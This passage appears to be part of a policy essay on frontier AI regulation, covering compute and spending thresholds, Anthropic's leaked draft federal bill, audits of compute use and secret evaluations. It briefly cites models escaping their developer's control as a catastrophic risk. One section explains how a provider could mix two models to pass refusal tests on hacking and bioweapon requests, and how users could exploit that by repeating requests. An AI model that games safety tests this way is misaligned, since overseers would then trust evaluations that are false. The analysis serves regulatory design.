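In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies instead of models. The threshold would measure the size of a company's AI effort, for example by its annual spending on AI research and development, instead of the compute used to train a model. A covered company would owe duties concerning its security, its internal use of AI and its other practices, whichever models it was training.

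Their argument has become stronger since. A developer that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would be outside California's law, even if it spent billions of dollars on research. If Jared Kaplan is right that the compute in a single training run no longer shows what a model can do, a company's total research budget is probably a better guide to whether it is at the frontier. Regulating the company also makes sense for incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which happened during internal testing.

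A spending threshold is still a notch. A company just above it could move research to a partner or reclassify some of its spending as ordinary product development, much as British companies moved debt to businesses that were not legally subsidiaries. But the leading developers spend far more than most others, so lawmakers could set the threshold in the gap, where few companies would be close enough to get below it easily.

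A threshold based on a company's research spending can miss models that are released outside the company that developed them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a small firm can remove the safeguards and release the result while spending almost nothing on research. The threshold would also miss a small laboratory with an unusually efficient training method. California and the EU both use a combination of company and model criteria. It seems sensible to combine a company threshold for organisation-wide duties with the power to examine a particular model wherever it came from.

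### US access to models before release

In 2026, the federal government used wide discretion in its dealings with AI companies without publishing its criteria. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

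A secret criterion creates the uncertainty of a standard without the precedents that gradually reduce it. Courts publish their reasons when they apply "reasonable care", so each decision helps other people understand what the words mean. Companies subject to the federal scheme learn only from their own treatment and what they hear about their rivals, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

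Secrecy prevents one kind of gaming, because a developer cannot aim for 1 percent below a limit it doesn't know. Publishing the details of a test for biological weapons could also help both developers trying to cheat and terrorists. These are good reasons to withhold test questions, but they don't justify withholding which models are covered, who decides, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal.

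The events of June also undermine the assumption that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Large companies can survive a three-week withdrawal, but a company that fears an unexplained withdrawal has a strong reason to seek officials' favour and to prefer a law that limits what those officials can do.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Apart from the 10^25 compute threshold that David Sacks criticised, its most important numbers concern harm. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*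 (2026), the risk would also have to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

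TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarks that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. Schauer's argument shows that any number is open to this objection: a limit of 10 deaths would leave out 9. The harder problem is that before a model is released, nobody can measure how many deaths it will cause. A developer, an evaluator and a judge would each have to forecast whether the model was above the limit, so the apparent bright line provides little of the certainty or easy enforcement that normally justifies a rule.

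The draft took its figures from California, where they define the risks that a large developer must assess. In the draft, they help decide whether the government can stop a product, which raises K in the notch model and increases the developer's incentive to obtain a low forecast. The draft might also miss damage spread over many incidents. If it counts each incident separately, as California does, a model that enabled a thousand cyberattacks costing $5 million each would fall below the limit despite causing $5 billion of damage.

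The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" narrow the power further because the government would have to prove every element. If foreseeability, imminence and the scale of the harm were independent, and the government had an 80 percent chance of convincing the judge on each, it would win about half the time.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the critics' other objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft allows developers to pay evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but that condition seems unlikely to protect an evaluator worried about being hired again.

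The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission matters a great deal. Suppose that blocking a safe model costs $200 million and allowing a dangerous one costs $2 billion. Blocking has the lower expected cost once the probability of danger exceeds

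200 / (200 + 2,000) = 9 percent.

A judge who waited until the danger was more likely than not would allow many models that this calculation would stop.

Anthropic's draft would also replace state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin believes this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, which would also replace similar state laws but would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set such standards or define a safe model. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, the draft starts with principles and gives the regulator no way to turn them into rules.

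There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since after the withdrawals in June a company would understandably want a court to hear its side and explain the decision. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and with ways to handle escaped models and automated AI research. But the law can protect against arbitrary officials without leaving out half of the harms that a judge should weigh or letting evaluators certify themselves.

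The draft is also weaker than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes that framework as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic at the time wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

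Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals and contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. Revising the wording on state laws could let states keep more of their power to act, but it would not change what the federal government has to prove in court.

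## Ways to make a threshold harder to game

Lawmakers can make a threshold harder to game by choosing a better measure or by changing the rules around the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in 2024, gives the fullest advice on what to measure. It describes four kinds of measure and recommends starting from the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, while one aimed at misuse could use test results for the relevant ability.

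| What the threshold measures | Possible AI measure | Example from another field | When a developer knows the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | US firms with ten or fewer workers need not keep certain injury logs | At any time |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US factories need a permit if they emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training |
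| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The closer a measure is to harm, the later developers learn its value. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, and they consider test results and impact promising but not ready. Experts don't agree on which tests to trust, and a developer that publishes a model's weights may not know who uses it. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check the figure, citing New York City's hiring law, under which employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

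Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presents SB 53 as drawing on these recommendations. Lawmakers only partly followed the advice on thresholds, since the statute defines a frontier model by compute alone.

### Designation below the threshold

In the EU, a developer that stops just short of 10^25 FLOP can still face the extra duties, because the Commission can designate its model as subject to them. This remedy works against every kind of gaming, and against outdated thresholds, because officials look at the model as well as the number. The AI Act lets them consider the model's size, training data, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

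How much the power to designate deters firms depends on how often officials use it. If a firm expects designation with probability q, stopping at the threshold saves it (1 − q)K on average, instead of K. In the earlier example, where crossing cost $4 million, firms stopped at the threshold if their best size was less than 20 units above it. A 50 percent chance of designation would reduce that range only to 14 units, and a 75 percent chance would reduce it to 10. A regulator that designates one or two models a year would therefore change few decisions.

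The drawback of this remedy is the discretion it gives regulators. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on risk assessment are "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because the assessment is subjective. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how disruptive an unexplained decision can be. A small developer also can't be certain it is exempt, though the Commission has to give it a chance to respond. There is little experience of the remedy in AI because the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

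### Joining several measures with "and" or "or"

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only if a developer passes both the compute and the revenue thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025. The table applies both thresholds to five invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Covered by "and" | Covered by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
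| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | No | Yes |
| Efficient AI developer | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with a small model | 10^24 | $30 billion | No | Yes |
| Small software company | 10^24 | $5 million | No | No |

If a rule applies only when two thresholds are both met, a company can escape it by lowering whichever number is easier to change, as Nvidia did with the A800. A rule that applies when either threshold is met is harder to escape, because the company would have to get below both.

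A rule that joins its measures with "or" covers more companies that pose little danger, such as the supermarket. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary company measures for this reason, and because they can miss small firms that build influential models, such as DeepSeek. Lawmakers could avoid covering the supermarket by joining two measures that both concern AI, such as training compute and spending on AI research. The rule would still cover the start-up, which would have to pay for compliance out of its investors' money.

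### Mixing models to pass a checklist

A regulator can also use several measures to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can work if the regulator sees only a model's outputs. In its setup, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence under which its earnings depend on its test results. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rules to expect a loss and stay out, and every provider that follows them to expect a profit.

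They proved that such licences exist only if the set of forbidden behaviours includes its own boundary and is convex, meaning that any random mixture of two forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. If the set is not convex, a provider can mix two forbidden behaviours to produce a permitted one.

A vendor can pass the four-fifths rule by combining two biased hiring tools. Suppose one tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, and another selects 30 percent of men and 50 percent of women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6, which fails the rule. If the vendor assigns each applicant to one of the two tools with equal probability, it will select about 40 percent of both groups, for a ratio of about 1.0. The vendor then passes, although a biased tool still evaluates every applicant.

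Checklists can usually be gamed too, even if each test on them would work alone, because a service can pass by mixing models that each fail. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70 percent of requests for help with hacking and more than 70 percent of requests about biological weapons. One model refuses 90 percent of the first kind and 60 percent of the second, and another does the reverse. Each fails one test, but a service that picks between them at random, with equal probability, refuses 75 percent of both kinds and passes. If each model always gives the same answer to the same request, a user who repeats each request until the model that refuses less of that kind replies will get help with at least 40 percent of the requests of either kind.

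The regulator can close the gap by also forbidding every mixture of forbidden behaviours, but this excludes honest providers. In the example, a single model that refuses 75 percent of both kinds would fail, and a model that did equally well on the two tests would have to refuse more than 85 percent of each to pass. The fix is unworkable for hiring tools, because a tool with equal selection rates would fail unless it selected more than 90 percent of all applicants.

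The theorem assumes that providers know how their models behave and act only on expected profit, and no AI law provides for licences of this kind. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning to people who write checklists than as a forecast of what companies will do. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could avoid the problem by testing each model separately.

### Duties that rise gradually

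In the earlier example, 19 firms shrank to exactly 100 units to avoid a cost that jumped to $4 million at the threshold. If firms instead paid $100,000 for each unit above 100, only the five with best sizes from 101 to 105 would stop at 100. The gap above the threshold would disappear, although every larger firm would shrink by 5 units.

Some AI duties could rise this way. A law could require more hours of outside testing, or have an auditor check more projects, as training compute increases. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest requiring more documentation in reports of more serious incidents. Other duties can't be divided. A developer either protects whistleblowers or doesn't, and a half-finished security system may not stop a thief.

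Existing laws use steps instead, such as California's separate compute and revenue thresholds, but steps can lead more firms to stop short of a threshold. If lawmakers split the $4 million cost into four well-spaced steps of $1 million, firms would stop short of a step if their best size was within 10 units above it. Those ranges total 40 units, so about twice as many firms would stop short as with a single threshold, though none would give up more than 10 units. Japan's narrower weight classes likewise produced new spikes.

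A gradual duty also makes accurate measurement important for every covered developer. Each would save money by understating its compute by a fifth, and the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by as much as 30 percent. With a single threshold, a developer at five times the limit gains nothing from an understatement of that size. If the gradual duty starts low enough to avoid any jump, it also covers small firms that a threshold would have exempted.

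### Counting across companies and families of models

Splitting fails if the law adds the pieces together. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call splitting or modifying computing jobs to avoid regulation "compute structuring", and they develop a way to detect it from what cloud companies can realistically observe about their customers' use of chips. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to observe it, and one that spreads the work over several cloud companies could be caught only if those companies shared data about their customers.

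The law can count related companies or models together, as California does with affiliates' revenue. A rule for model families would add a parent model's compute to that of the smaller models distilled from it, which the EU currently doesn't do. Counting them together is not enough on its own, since firms splitting into smaller companies only partly explained the spike in French firms with 49 employees.

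Adding up revenue across a corporate group, or compute across related models, can burden small organisations unfairly. A start-up controlled by a large company is tested on the whole group's revenue, even if it has little money of its own. Under a family rule, a university that distils a small model from a huge one would have most of the parent model's compute counted towards its total.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, says that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It says lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. It supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that the government can check.

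Mistakes about coverage matter less when the main duty is to provide information. A harmless company that the law covers by accident loses fairly little, and developers have less reason to game the threshold. That is an argument for applying disclosure duties broadly and being more careful about which companies face duties that can delay a release.

### Anti-avoidance rules

An anti-avoidance rule lets officials disregard arrangements that a company made mainly to escape a duty. A tax example is the US Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company held, but she would have owed tax on a dividend if the company had paid them out to her directly. Instead she created a second company, had the shares moved into it and dissolved it within days to receive them, claiming the lower tax that applied to a corporate reorganisation. She had followed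 the wording of the statute, but the Court refused her the lower tax because the second company had no business purpose. In 2010 Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code.

A similar rule for AI would work best against splitting, timing and accounting tricks. If a developer published its synthetic data solely to get under the EU's threshold, officials could count the compute used to generate it. The rule could also have applied to the A800, since Nvidia had no reason other than the export limit to sell a chip with slower links.

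Motive is much harder to prove when a technique has a common commercial use, as distillation does. A company that used distillation to stay under a threshold could truthfully say it also had a commercial reason. The rule also can't do much about a developer that really trains a smaller, weaker model, and it shouldn't if the model poses less risk.

A company that wants to be sure of its position under such a rule needs a lawyer's opinion on its purposes, which takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of a leading developer's. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by letting companies ask for a ruling in advance, but the regulator would then need staff who understand how developers train models.

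### Scheduled revision

Revising thresholds is the main remedy when they become outdated, but it also helps against gaming if officials act before companies recover the cost of exploiting a gap. The US government rewrote its chip rules several times, but Nvidia still sold each generation of redesigned chips for months.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but expects its compute threshold to need repeated updates, because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Lawmakers could write such a rate into the statute, so that the threshold fell automatically and nobody could lobby over each change. But the rate would be hard to choose. Over three years, a 16-month doubling time would divide the threshold by about 5, while the nine-month doubling time cited earlier would divide it by 16. A formula also can't replace a metric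 that has stopped working, and Bommasani and colleagues stress that lawmakers need a way to change the metric as well as the threshold's value.

Somebody therefore needs the power to revise the threshold. In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. Legislators are accountable to voters, but they are slow and companies lobby them. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. An agency can act faster, but companies lobby agencies too, and agency staff depend on the companies for much of what they know.

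As a sensible compromise, the legislature could let an agency raise or lower the threshold within set limits, and change the metric after publishing its evidence and hearing objections. The legislature could still overrule the agency. Small firms would need notice of changes, since a company that planned a training run under one threshold might otherwise finish it under another. But notice would also give all companies time to rush models through under the old rule.

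Three federal bills would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The SAFE AI Act would let the government set safety standards, and could even limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and unlike the July version it would leave stronger state laws in place.

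Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, by then a developer would need a quarter of the compute to reach the same ability, so any compute figure in the rules would need revising before it applied.

### Auditing compute disclosures

The remedies so far do little against a company that reports a false number. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that almost any limit on AI research needs this kind of audited disclosure. Otherwise, a company could obey the limit on the chips outsiders can see and break it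 on the others.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could disclose what it uses its compute for. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what code and data. It sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor then verifies the disclosure. In the paper's example of a company that has not slowed down, 64 percent of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research.

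Dean and Larsen estimate that auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure depends on safeguards beyond the basic procedure, which they consider too weak on its own to verify a slowdown. It also depends on a workable definition of capabilities research, which they concede is hard to define crisply. A company could label as safety research an experiment that improves its models, or move the work to computers outside the audit, and Dean and Larsen note that people can do either without openly lying.

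An error of 6 percent could still matter. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap of 15 percent on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

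One check is to publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research that a company says does not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had mislabelled 5 percent of the compute used for this research, the sample would have about a 79 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The chance would be about 45 percent if it had mislabelled 2 percent. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

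Existing hardware makes the auditor's job harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that current commercial AI chips, including the Nvidia H100, have no trustworthy way to record how people use them. Someone who controls a chip's host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's usage counters. An auditor must therefore compare the company's logs with other evidence, such as electricity use, chip purchases and interviews with staff. The 6 percent figure is best read as a target for a well-designed audit, since no company has yet shown that it can meet that target.

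### Tests the developer cannot see in advance

Auditors can also keep their test questions secret. A developer that doesn't know the questions can't train on them or remove just the knowledge they cover. If the auditor also chooses the model version, the tools and the number of attempts, the developer can't arrange a weak test. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions, so the auditor needs either a large supply of new ones or machines that the developer can't monitor. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good, so someone other than the auditor should review it.

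The federal bills differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. Government evaluators don't need to win contracts from the companies they test, but they answer to politicians. The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

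In California, audits are still voluntary. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one state law creates government-approved auditors, with the criteria for approving them due by May 2027. In a lawsuit over harm from a developer's AI, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. A second law will require AI auditors to register from 2029. The governor's November review recommended going much further by placing independent monitors inside the companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the review's recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

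Auditors can lose their independence without being bribed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who signed a public statement against Anthropic in November, said that several safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He is a critic of the company and did not name the groups, but evaluators who depend on a developer for access face the same pressure. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common levy. The levy should rise with a company's size, since a fixed fee could be a serious expense for a start-up.

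Auditors also need records to examine. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation must follow. A developer could therefore report an incident on time but delete the logs under its ordinary retention policy, leaving an auditor unable to check its account.
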